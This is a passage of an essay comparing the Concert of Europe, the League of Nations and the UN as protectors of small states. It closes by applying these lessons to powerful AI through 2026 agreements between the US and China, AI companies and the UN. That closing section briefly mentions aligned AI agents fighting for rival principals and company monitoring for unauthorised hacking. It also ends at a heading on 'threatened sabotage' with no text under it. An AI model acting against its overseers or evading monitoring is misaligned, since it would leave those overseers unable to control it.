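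The powers then had to enforce the guarantee against one of themselves. When the Dutch attacked in August 1831, Belgium called on France, whose army drove them back and then stayed, despite a promise to withdraw. Britain's foreign secretary, Palmerston, wrote that "the French must go out of Belgium, or we shall have a general war". Prussia threatened to move troops into its Rhine provinces, and in September the French left. The next year a French army and a British fleet forced the Dutch out of Antwerp, over Austrian and Prussian protests. The Netherlands and Belgium signed a treaty in April 1839, and the five powers guaranteed Belgium's independence and permanent neutrality. The conference, rather than Belgium, had set the terms, which divided Luxembourg between the two countries and required Belgium to give back land it occupied.

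The guarantee kept Belgium at peace for 75 years. On 4 August 1914 Germany, which had inherited Prussia's obligation, invaded Belgium to reach France. Britain, which also wanted to keep Germany away from the Channel coast, demanded a withdrawal and went to war when Germany refused. Germany was already at war with France and Russia, so breaking the guarantee added only one great power to its enemies. Three of the five guarantors fought the invader, while Austria-Hungary, the fifth, fought on Germany's side. Germany occupied nearly all of Belgium until 1918. Russia made a separate peace in March of that year, but Britain, France and their other allies won the war in November, and Belgium recovered its independence.

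### What separated the outcomes

In 1815 Russia, Austria and Prussia made Cracow a free city under their joint protection. After a Polish uprising in 1846, Austria annexed it with the consent of the other two.

| Case | Outcome | Buffer between rivals? | Fear of revolution | Division among the powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Poland, 1772** | Partition | Yes | Slight | The three neighbours agreed on shares |
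| **Poland, 1814–15** | Partition | Yes | Slight | Sharp, but nobody fought Russia over it |
| **Saxony, 1814–15** | Partition, limited to two-fifths | Yes | Slight | Sharp, with a treaty preparing for war |
| **Naples, 1821** | Coercion | Partly | Strong | Britain dissented but did not resist |
| **Spain, 1823** | Coercion | No | Strong | Britain dissented but did not resist |
| **Greece, 1821–30** | No help, then protection | Partly | Strong at first | Each feared that another would act alone |
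| **Belgium, 1830–39** | Protection | Yes | Moderate | Sharp, with threats of war |
| **Cracow, 1846** | Annexation | Slightly | Strong | The three protectors agreed |

Poland and Belgium both lay between rivals, so position alone does not explain their different fates. Larger studies suggest that Poland's was more typical. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that each rival fears the other will take the state between them and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so each has a reason to move first. After controlling for power and alliances, she found that buffer states were significantly more likely to cease to exist than other states. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) also found strong support for this idea, and none for the competing idea that territorial disputes cause both the buffer position and the state's death.

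In *State Death*, Fazal allows for rare exceptions where something limits the neighbours' resources or incentives. Belgium fits this description because France could not keep any of it without facing Britain and Prussia, and Britain did not want to divide it. In 1772 no outside power did as much for Poland, and its three neighbours could each take a piece without letting the others get ahead.

Fear of revolution explains why the great powers used coercion better than it explains where they used it. They feared revolution partly because it could lead to war between them. Müller, in *The Concert of Europe*, points out that unrest in small countries tended to draw in the large ones, which then clashed as they competed for influence there. But the powers promptly recognised the new French government after the revolution of July 1830 and accepted the Belgian revolution soon afterwards. Schroeder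 concludes that governments decided whether to intervene in revolutions within their own spheres of influence according to their interests, whatever their doctrine. Austria could invade Naples at little risk, while an intervention in Belgium could have started a general war.

Disagreement among the powers comes closest to explaining who received protection, but only when a power was prepared to act on it. British disapproval did not save Naples or Spain, while the threat of war got the French out of Belgium and saved three-fifths of Saxony. Belgium and Cracow both had a guarantee, but Belgium's guarantors were rivals, and for most of a century each could expect others to resist if it broke its word. Cracow's three protectors all wanted to suppress Polish nationalism, and once they agreed to end the city's independence, nobody was left to enforce their promise.

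Rivalry alone would not have been enough for Belgium either. The powers also had to agree on a solution that gave the country to none of them, and their habit of meeting probably helped. But the table has only eight cases, and most are crises large enough to have set great powers against one another. It would not include a small state that was left alone because nobody wanted it.

### Were small states safer under the Concert?

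Schroeder, the Concert's strongest defender, thinks small states were safer under it. In the eighteenth century, he argues, they were "pawns on the great-power chessboard", which the great powers conquered, exchanged or handed out as compensation. In his view, a small state between 1815 and 1848 could be more confident than in any earlier or later era that no great power would conquer or annex it.

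Schroeder's explanation rests on the structure of the Vienna settlement rather than on kindness. The settlement surrounded the great powers with what he calls intermediary bodies, smaller states that served as buffers and shared spheres of influence. These states made it harder for the powers to fight by keeping them apart, and gave them something to manage together. The German Confederation, for example, was a league of independent states that Austria and Prussia had to lead jointly, so neither could simply take its half. Schroeder admits that statesmen did not plan most of this. They made the arrangements for more immediate reasons and got a better system than they had aimed for.

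Small states could also sometimes resist the great powers. Piedmont and the Pope blocked Metternich's plan for an Italian league under Austrian leadership, and the Dutch and Belgians obstructed a united Europe for most of the 1830s. Even the revolutions of 1848 to 1850, which brought fighting to much of the continent, changed no international boundary.

Fewer people died in battle as well. Schroeder cites estimates of 1,858,000 battlefield deaths in European wars from 1715 to 1792, or about 24,000 a year, and 635,000 from 1815 to 1914, or about 6,400 a year. Europe's population nearly doubled in between, so he puts the ratio of deaths per head at between seven and eight to one. He warns that the figures are rough, and he leaves out the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War. The people of small states shared in this benefit.

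The cases mostly support Schroeder on annexation. Naples and Spain survived foreign invasions as states, which they might well not have done a century earlier, and Greece and Belgium were new states. Cracow is the clear exception between 1815 and 1848. But Schroeder's count begins once the Vienna settlement was in place, so it leaves out the states whose disappearance the settlement confirmed. The powers had declined to restore a Polish state, so Poland had none to lose after 1815. Venetia, a republic until Napoleon's time, went to Austria. In Germany, larger states had absorbed most of the free cities and church territories during the Napoleonic period, and the settlement left these gains largely in place.

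Counting small states over a longer period gives a much worse picture. In *Small states in world politics*, Maass tracked their number from 1648 to the present. The chapter *Power politics and small state survival* argues that the old balance of power let them survive in historically large numbers, although nobody had designed it to protect them. The Holy Roman Empire also helped by serving as a defensive organisation for its many German members. *Small state survival in a system of collective hegemony* (2017), which covers 1815 to 1918, shows the number continuing to fall in the first half of the nineteenth century and nearly collapsing later. Maass attributes this to the Concert's resemblance to an oligopoly, arguing that small states became less able to survive when the great powers formed a cartel, and again when they split into hostile camps.

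The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Wivel (2019), in *Book review : Small states in world politics*, gives Maass's definition of small states as "units that are individually irrelevant to the states system". A count based on this definition gives a minor German principality as much weight as any other small state, and many such principalities disappeared when Germany and Italy unified between 1859 and 1871. By then the Concert was at its weakest, and Piedmont, which absorbed the other Italian states, was not a great power. Schroeder's claim that small states were unusually safe covers only the years up to 1848, so it can be true even if the century as a whole was bad for them.

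The unifications still count against the Concert as a protector of smaller states. Schroeder himself remarks that the other powers readily accepted the enlarged Prussia and Piedmont into their circle and never tried to reverse the unifications. They had strong reasons to avoid another war, but the states that disappeared had no seat in the Concert, and the powers could make peace with one another without them.

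### A safe state and a free people

Schroeder's argument concerns the survival of states. The Kingdom of Naples survived 1821 with its king and borders intact, but a foreign army, with the approval of an international congress, abolished its parliament and the constitution its revolutionaries had won. The difference between being safe and having a say in one's own affairs would also matter to humans under the protection of AI systems.

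Schroeder replies that critics confuse the Vienna system for conducting relations between states with Metternich's programme for governing them from within. The distinction is fair up to a point. Britain and France belonged to the system but rejected much of the programme, and liberal constitutions gained ground in western Europe during the 1830s and 1840s without a great-power war. But Schroeder also says that Metternich and his allies used the Vienna treaties to justify repression, and that from 1819 they kept arrangements in Germany, Italy and Poland from developing and used them only to preserve the status quo. The treaties gave people in those places no protection against this, because the powers that had promised to uphold the settlement were using it against them.

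Even a real guarantee could limit a people's freedom to govern itself. In 1815 the powers restored Switzerland as a neutral confederation, which Schroeder thinks the quarrelling Swiss cantons could not have done themselves. The powers also wrote its constitution into the Vienna settlement, which prevented any one of them from controlling Swiss affairs but gave them all a right to hold the Swiss to their international obligations. Until 1848 Switzerland's neighbours made considerable use of that right to intervene, in Schroeder's judgement sometimes with good reason and sometimes illegitimately.

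## Universal collective security, from the League to the Security Council

Under the Concert, a small state's safety depended on whether the great powers cared about its territory and whether they disagreed over it. The founders of the League of Nations wanted protection that depended on neither. In Article 10 of the League's Covenant, which took effect in January 1920, every member promised to preserve the territory and independence of all the others. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of the Covenant committed an act of war against all the other members, who had to cut off trade and finance with it at once. The duty to send troops was weaker, because the Council could only recommend what forces each member should contribute.

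### Three norms and nine requirements

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) reduces the theory behind the League to three norms. He criticises the theory but takes much of his account from Inis Claude, a political scientist who sympathised with it.

Collective security depends on three norms. First, states give up force as a means of changing the status quo, though they can still negotiate changes to borders. Second, they treat an attack on any member as an attack on themselves and respond automatically and together, even if they have nothing at stake. Third, they trust one another to do both. Mearsheimer considers trust the most important, because a state that relies on the pact will neglect its alliances and its position in the balance of power. If the other members then fail to defend it, it is more exposed than if it had never joined.

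The pact is attractive because it promises to set every other state against an aggressor, whereas a balance of power usually produces a coalition only just large enough to win. A government that expects to face everyone else has no reason to attack, so even states that do not accept the rule against conquest may come to obey it. This assumes what Claude called "the lonely aggressor", a violator that may have an accomplice or two but is otherwise isolated. Mearsheimer thinks such a system could cope with at most two aggressive major powers, and then only with difficulty. Even two well-armed minor powers might overstretch it.

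Some critics say such a pact is possible only when nobody needs it, because states that all accept the status quo will not attack one another. Mearsheimer rejects this as unfair, because the pact needs only most states to accept the status quo and exists to deal with the few that don't.

His own two objections both concern trust. The first is that the theory does not explain how states would learn to trust one another. Its supporters concede, by preparing for aggressors, that no state can be certain of another's intentions, so armed states with no government above them still have the same reasons to fear one another. The second is that the pact works only if many demanding conditions hold at once, and governments know this when they decide whether to rely on it.

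He counts nine of these conditions. Members must agree on who the aggressor is, although people still argue about who started the First World War. They must regard every conquest as wrong, including Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, which drove out Pol Pot's murderous regime in 1979. They must be willing to fight their friends and rely on their old enemies. They must share the burden even though each would rather leave it to others, and act quickly without knowing beforehand who will be on which side. They must let every local war become an international one. Their governments must give up the freedom to debate whether to fight. People who support the pact because they abhor war must be ready to fight one.

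Several of these conditions would also cause problems for a concert or an alliance. Allies try to shift the burden of fighting to one another too, as Mearsheimer notes of Britain, France and Russia in the First World War. The conditions unique to a universal pact arise because it allows no exceptions. If its members decide that a distant war is not worth joining, they break their promise to the victim, whereas a concert can make the same decision and carry on.

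Claude himself accepted "unrealistic" as a fair description of the theory. In 1992 he wrote that he had concluded some thirty years earlier that putting it into practice was "not a possibility to be taken seriously". Mearsheimer says he found hardly any scholar who defended the idea without such reservations.

The scholars Mearsheimer was attacking mostly declined to defend collective security too. Keohane and Martin (1995) replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* that institutionalists expect international institutions to help states cooperate only where those states already share significant interests. They therefore did not endorse the ideal form of collective security, and they praised Claude's critique of it. Wendt (1995) objected that collective security is an approach to international order rather than a theory of institutions. If he is right, its failures are weak evidence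 about whether institutions matter in general.

*Collective Security beyond the Cold War*, edited by George Downs in 1994, addresses the criticism more directly. Its recurring theme is that ambitious but imperfect systems may have advantages, and so may systems less ambitious than the League. The factors that limit collective security also limit alliances and other joint action by states, and their effect depends on the system's design and setting. This is a good answer to the objection that members of the pact will try to free-ride. It is a weaker answer to the objection that the pact would be slower than an alliance, because allies who know their likely enemy can plan years ahead for war.

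### Whether every state has to join

The League never included every great power, so it matters whether a pact can survive without some of them. In a 1994 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll used a computer simulation of a system of states to study how collective security affects their survival. George Downs and Keisuke Iida addressed the problem theoretically in Downs's volume. Mearsheimer cites both works for the view that some states can stay outside a pact if its members can still confront any aggressor with overwhelming force.

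The importance of that proviso is easiest to see with numbers. In the earlier hypothetical world of five strong states and twenty weak ones, suppose that each strong state has 15 units of military strength and each weak state has 1.25, for a total of 100. One strong state attacks a weak one, whose strength does not count. Suppose also that "overwhelming" means at least three times the violator's strength.

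| Who acts | Strength against the violator or violators | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **All the other states** | 83.75 against 15 | 5.6 |
| **Two strong states stay out** | 53.75 against 15 | 3.6 |
| **Three strong states stay out** | 38.75 against 15 | 2.6 |
| **Two strong states stay out, and one later joins the violator** | 53.75 against 30 | 1.8 |
| **Two strong violators, opposed by all the others** | 68.75 against 30 | 2.3 |

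The pact can do without two of the four remaining strong states if nearly everyone else takes part, but not without three, however loyal the weak states are. The fourth case worries Mearsheimer because a state that stays out avoids the burden of enforcement and may grow stronger relative to the members, and nobody can guarantee that it will remain peaceful.

The table also assumes that members know who will act. If the weak states send nothing, three of the four strong ones are needed. If each strong state independently has a 90 per cent chance of turning up, the chance of getting at least three is about 95 per cent. This drops to about 65 per cent if each has a 70 per cent chance, and to about 31 per cent if each has a 50 per cent chance. In practice the chance of getting three would probably fall faster, because a government that doubts the others will come has a good reason to stay at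 home.

*Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos 2026, *International Organization*) models this uncertainty together with free-riding. One state may challenge a status quo defended by a great power and any number of partners. Each defender knows its own cost of fighting, but the others do not. How far the great power dominates the coalition determines whether free-riding or doubt about who will fight may weaken deterrence. If the great power gains more from war, deterrence improves, but its partners also free-ride more. Making the coalition larger or more capable can strengthen or weaken deterrence, again depending on the great power's dominance.

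### The League without a willing enforcer

The League had some success in the 1920s. Mearsheimer credits it with settling a dispute between Finland and Sweden over the Åland Islands in 1920, and with forcing Greek, Italian and Yugoslav troops out of Albania a year later. But when France occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, in January 1923, France refused to let the League consider the matter and threatened to leave if the League intervened. France, Britain, Italy and Japan had permanent seats on the League's Council, but the United States never joined the League.

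Japan provided the first serious test. On 18 September 1931, officers of the Japanese army guarding a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, set off an explosion on the line and blamed the Chinese. The army used the incident as a pretext to occupy the whole region. China appealed to the League. In October, thirteen members of the Council voted to call for a Japanese withdrawal, but the decision had to be unanimous and Japan voted against it. The Council then sent a commission of inquiry under Britain's Lord Lytton, which reported a year after the invasion. By then Japan had set up a nominally independent state, Manchukuo.

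In February 1933 the League's Assembly adopted a report, based on Lytton's findings, that refused to recognise Manchukuo. Forty-two members voted for it and only Japan voted against. Japan left the League and kept Manchuria. No member fought for China or imposed economic sanctions, though nearly all had agreed on what had happened. Britain and France were reluctant to risk their Asian possessions in a war with Japan, and the two other powers best placed to resist it, the United States and the Soviet Union, were outside the League.

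Members went further for Abyssinia (now Ethiopia), which had joined the League in 1923. Italy invaded on 3 October 1935. Within days the Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant, and about fifty members agreed to take part in sanctions. From 18 November they stopped selling arms and certain raw materials to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods.

League members did not stop selling Italy oil, which its army needed for vehicles and aircraft. They worried that American companies would replace whatever they withheld, and British and French ministers also feared that an oil embargo would lead Mussolini, Italy's dictator, to attack them. Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, wrote in his memoirs that Mussolini later said oil sanctions would have forced him to withdraw within a week. Schmidt's recollection of a boast is not proof,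 but it suggests that the members left out the measure most likely to work.

Britain and France were also cautious because they had been trying to keep Italy on their side against Germany, and they now had to choose between Italy and Abyssinia. In December the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, privately agreed on a plan to end the war by dividing Abyssinia. Italy would receive large areas outright and a zone in the south for economic expansion and settlement, while Abyssinia would get a strip of land leading to the sea. When French newspapers published the plan, the British public was so angry that the government abandoned it and Hoare resigned.

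The plan resembled the great-power bargains over Poland and Saxony, except that the Covenant bound Britain and France to defend the territory they proposed to give away. The public protest showed that a universal promise could make such a bargain harder to carry out, but it did not help Abyssinia, because no government replaced the plan with a stronger policy. Abyssinia fought alone, Italian troops entered its capital in May 1936, and the League ended its sanctions in July.

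Mearsheimer lists four other tests of the League in the 1930s: the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay, Japan's wider invasion of China, Germany's occupation of the Rhineland and the Soviet attack on Finland. He judges that the League failed in all of them. He also considers the League the only collective security system that has operated, which leaves a single case to learn from, and that case did not include the United States, then potentially the strongest power in the world.

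### Korea and Kuwait

The United Nations replaced the League in 1945. Its Security Council can order members to impose sanctions and can authorise the use of force, but any permanent member can veto either. The permanent members are the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's seat in 1991.

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The Soviet Union was North Korea's patron and could have vetoed any response, but its delegate had been boycotting the Council since January because the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat. In his absence, the Council called on North Korea to withdraw, recommended on 27 June that members help the South, and then asked the United States to name a commander for the forces. President Truman had ordered American air and naval forces to help the South before the Council recommended it.

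Sixteen countries sent combat troops. South Korea supplied a large share of the forces, and the United States most of the rest. When the Soviet delegate returned in August, his veto blocked further action by the Council, so the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, took over political decisions about the war. In October it supported steps to unify Korea, and United Nations forces advanced far into the North. China then entered the war against them. The fighting ended in 1953 near the original border. The war killed some two to three million people, most of them Koreans.

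South Korea survived as a state, which counts in favour of the United Nations as a protector. But neither Korea was a member at the time, so the countries that defended the South were not keeping a promise to a fellow member. The defence also depended on an accident of diplomacy and on an American government that wanted to stop the spread of communism.

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 fitted the theory much more closely. One member had tried to abolish another, and almost nobody disputed who was to blame. The Council condemned the invasion the same day and imposed a trade embargo four days later. In November it authorised members to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Twelve of the fifteen Council members, including the Soviet Union, voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. A coalition of more than thirty countries under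 American command began bombing in January and drove Iraq's army out by the end of February.

The United States provided most of the troops but, as Aspenia Online's *The elusive Concert of Powers* recalls, had to ask its friends to pay most of the bill. Powerful states had strong reasons of their own to act, because Iraq might next have threatened Saudi Arabia, which had the world's largest known oil reserves. Mearsheimer calls the case unusual and says the coalition was slow to form. He argues that states in danger will not put much faith in a system whose help arrives months after they have been conquered. Kuwait did recover its government and territory, but a state without rich neighbours or powerful friends might have received no help at all.

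The success revived interest in collective security, which also drew warnings. Rendall (2002), in *Concerts and Collective Security*, reports that critics expected a new European system to fail. They feared that it might first lull states into complacency and make them slow to balance against an aggressor. In that case, a weak pact could be worse than none. Abyssinia is not really an example of this, since it had no strong ally to give up when it joined the League.

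### A concert inside a universal body

President Franklin Roosevelt's first plan for the postwar world was close to a pure concert. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China would be "Four Policemen". According to Aspenia Online, Roosevelt wanted the four to monopolise military power, especially air power, keep order in their own areas and act together against major threats. This would have given each country something like a sphere of influence.

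He had to change the plan because other governments and the American public wanted an organisation open to all states. *The False Premise of Realism* (Ruggie, 1995) describes the result as a hybrid, a collective security organisation based on a concert of power. Its founders designed it, in Ruggie's words, "to be used by, but not against, the permanent members".

The veto allows a permanent member of the Security Council that attacks a neighbour to lawfully block sanctions or military action against itself. Article 27 of the United Nations Charter requires a member that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when it votes on enforcement.

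Smaller states objected to the veto when fifty governments met in San Francisco in 1945 to finish the Charter. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, accepted that the great powers would keep it over enforcement, but he wanted to remove it from the peaceful settlement of disputes. He thought one powerful state should not be able to stop the others from even trying to mediate. Before the vote on his amendment, the American senator Tom Connally told the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy in front of them. The conference committee rejected the amendment by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

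Connally was making a threat, but there was also a serious argument for the veto. Without a veto, the great powers would probably not have joined, and an organisation without them would have repeated the League's weakness. If a majority could order military action against the United States or the Soviet Union, the organisation's members would have to either fight a world war or suffer the humiliation of ignoring their own decision. The small states accepted an unequal charter because the great powers offered them no alternative.

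Members were supposed to supply the Council with forces under standing agreements. Ruggie reports that by mid-1947 the United States was proposing 20 ground divisions, 1,250 bombers, 2,250 fighters and six aircraft carriers, though he thinks that by then its officials had probably designed the proposal for the Soviet Union to reject. Negotiations over the agreements failed as the Cold War developed, so the Council had to rely on states that volunteered in Korea and Kuwait.

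Two crises in the autumn of 1956 showed how much collective security then depended on the strongest members. Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal. After Britain and France vetoed resolutions in the Security Council, the matter went to the General Assembly. President Eisenhower was furious with his allies, and the United States sponsored resolutions calling for a ceasefire and withdrawal. It also put heavy economic pressure on Britain, whose currency was in difficulty. Ruggie recounts that the invaders then offered to hand over what they called a police action to a United Nations force. Ten middle-sized and smaller countries supplied its troops, which eventually numbered 6,000 and supervised the withdrawal. Egypt accepted the force on its territory, but Israel refused to.

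In the same weeks, the Soviet army crushed an uprising in Hungary. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution in the Security Council, and the General Assembly condemned the intervention and demanded that the troops leave. They stayed, because no state was willing to fight a nuclear power over Hungary. Vetoes had blocked the Council in both crises, but Egypt fared better because the United States was prepared to coerce Britain and France, two weaker permanent members that depended on it.

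Ukraine's position in 2022 was closer to Hungary's. When Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, but Britain and the United States did not promise to defend them. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. The next day it vetoed a Security Council resolution that deplored the invasion and demanded withdrawal. Eleven members voted for the resolution, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The General Assembly passed a similar resolution on 2 March by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Many states decided on their own to supply Ukraine with weapons and money and to impose sanctions on Russia, but none of them sent an army.

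| Case | Violator | Who decided | Who fought for the victim | Result for the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manchuria, 1931–33** | Japan, permanent member of the League Council | League Council, then Assembly | China alone | Lost the territory |
| **Abyssinia, 1935–36** | Italy, permanent member of the League Council | League Council and members; Britain and France in private | Abyssinia alone | Conquered |
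| **Korea, 1950–53** | North Korea, later with China | Security Council, then General Assembly | South Korea, the United States and fifteen others | Survived, at enormous cost |
| **Suez, 1956** | Israel, Britain and France | General Assembly, under American leadership | Egypt alone; the United States applied economic pressure | Recovered the territory |
| **Hungary, 1956** | Soviet Union, permanent member | General Assembly, after a veto | Hungarians alone | Remained under Soviet control |
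| **Kuwait, 1990–91** | Iraq | Security Council | A coalition led by the United States | Restored |
| **Ukraine, 2022** | Russia, permanent member | General Assembly, after a veto | Ukraine, with foreign weapons and money | No collective force sent |

In every case where the victim recovered or survived through outside action, the United States wanted that result and was prepared to make the sacrifices it required. A majority vote was never enough without a willing great power, whether the rules required unanimity, allowed a veto or gave every state one vote. The strongest member chose which victims to help, but the votes were still useful. The resolutions on Kuwait made it easier for other governments to join the coalition, and the Assembly gave Britain and France a way to leave Egypt without simply surrendering to American pressure.

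### The case for returning to a concert

Charles and Clifford Kupchan sympathised with collective security but thought its ideal form was too demanding. In a 1991 article in *International Security*, they defined that form as a binding commitment by all members to respond to aggression "whenever and wherever it might occur". After setting out its strengths and flaws, they recommended a concert for Europe instead. Humphreys names several other writers who wanted an architecture like the Concert's after the Cold War.

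The Kupchans still considered this a form of collective security. They placed collective security arrangements on a continuum from the ideal form to concerts. In their version, a small group of major powers would guide a wider European body and decide by informal negotiation how to respond to each crisis. The powers would still compete, but they would oppose aggression together and have regular ways to reassure one another. The Kupchans claimed that this would deter an aggressor better than leaving each state to balance for itself, without requiring governments to promise in advance to fight everywhere.

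Mearsheimer denies that a concert is a weaker form of collective security. In his view, great powers in a concert coordinate their balancing, often by establishing spheres of influence, because it suits them, and they are not expected to weaken their own position. Universal collective security requires them to put their particular interests aside.

This seems right about the promise each arrangement makes, but too strict about what governments can do. For more than eighty years, the members of Roosevelt's hybrid have applied the universal rule when the leading powers agree and suspended it when one of them is the violator. Mearsheimer could reply that such a body is a concert with a universal membership list. But that list still has some value for a small state attacked by another small state, because it gives the victim a right to bring its case before the powers.

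Thirty years later, Charles Kupchan returned to the idea with Richard Haass, a former American diplomat, in a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay proposing a global concert of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. Power and influence would determine membership, whatever a state's values or form of government. According to Aspenia Online's summary, members would favour existing borders and reject using force to change them or overthrow governments, except where there was an international consensus. The concert would be a place for consultation, and the United Nations would continue alongside it. Regional organisations such as the African Union would have delegations at the concert's headquarters, and members would invite them when discussing their regions.

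The regional delegations resemble the right to a hearing that the European powers gave smaller states in 1818. They would be better than complete exclusion, but a delegate from a regional organisation might not represent the state under discussion. The exception for consensus could also endanger a state whose government all six members disliked. In 1846 one of Cracow's protectors was able to annex it because the others consented.

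Aspenia Online questions whether the plan could work at all. At the end of the Cold War, the political scientist Richard Rosecrance named three conditions for a concert: all the great powers take part, they share a basic ideological consensus, and they renounce war and expansion as ways of competing. Haass and Kupchan hoped to do without much of the ideological consensus, but they still needed restraint in the use of force. Aspenia Online doubts that China would rule out force over Taiwan, which China regards as an internal matter. A concert that openly gave each member a sphere of influence would better match how great powers behave, but world opinion would reject it, and Haass and Kupchan did not want one.

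Legitimacy is another difficulty. Canada and Australia protested against Roosevelt's Four Policemen, and Brazil, Nigeria, South Africa, Turkey, Iran and Indonesia might be just as unwilling to accept a lower rank. According to Aspenia Online, American politicians and officials were also not ready to share leadership.

When Haass and Kupchan proposed a concert, Aspenia Online described Russia as apparently deterred, for the time being, from taking more territory. A year later, Russia invaded Ukraine and broke the rule on which the concert would have rested. The concert would have given Russia, but not Ukraine, a seat in the discussion of what to do next.

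## What changes when the powers are AI systems

The members of the Concert, the League and the United Nations have all been states. The members of an order for powerful AI could be states that field AI systems, companies that build them, or AI systems acting for themselves. States and companies have made limited arrangements about AI, including several in 2026. AI systems have made none, because no AI system has the legal standing or the resources of its own to make and keep an agreement.

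A promise between governments restrains an AI system only as far as one of those governments controls it. Even perfect control would not guarantee peace. Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that aligning AI agents with the people they serve does not prevent conflict if those people have diverging interests. An American system and a Chinese one could each obey its government and still fight the other.

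### Two governments

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue.

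The channel needs more groundwork than a telephone line does. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

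The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi spoke more generally, calling on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

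This arrangement resembles a concert more than any other made so far. Two leading powers consult each other, and if Bessent's account is right, each has accepted a limit on its own conduct. But the powers of 1815 expected to approve changes to the status quo jointly, whereas the terms announced in 2026 do not require either government to consult the other before deploying a more powerful system. They also give other countries no part in the talks. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

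### Six companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which build advanced AI models, and Nvidia, which designs the chips that run them. According to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promised to hire an outside auditor and to have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. The companies will meet regularly to update their standards.

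Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

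The accord combines self-restraint with regular meetings, as a concert does. But each company's promises concern only its own models, so if one company breaks a promise, the other five have no duty to respond. Unlike the great powers of 1815, the companies are also subject to a government. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition regulator, is already investigating several AI companies and can compel their executives to testify.

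The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would shut out competitors. If companies succeeded, the accord's signatories would resemble a cartel more than a concert of powers. Other critics think the accord is too weak to matter. In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

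### Every government

The United Nations has the only arrangement that includes everyone. All 193 member states established its scientific panel on AI by resolution, and the panel has 40 researchers, according to Finlay's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

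A few days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which each has an equal seat. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals had sent written submissions. Governments put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, a co-chair, hoped the dialogue would spark "AI's San Francisco moment".

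The San Francisco conference of 1945 created the Security Council with the great powers' consent. The Geneva dialogue has no such council, and the countries that matter most have not offered to submit to one. Tammsaar told UN News, in an interview republished by allAfrica, that the United States and China have nearly all the developers of the most advanced AI. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that on 19 November Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation of AI and would not let it happen. The United Nations therefore has the universal membership of a collective security pact, but not the promise to act against a violator.

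### Order by threatened sabotage

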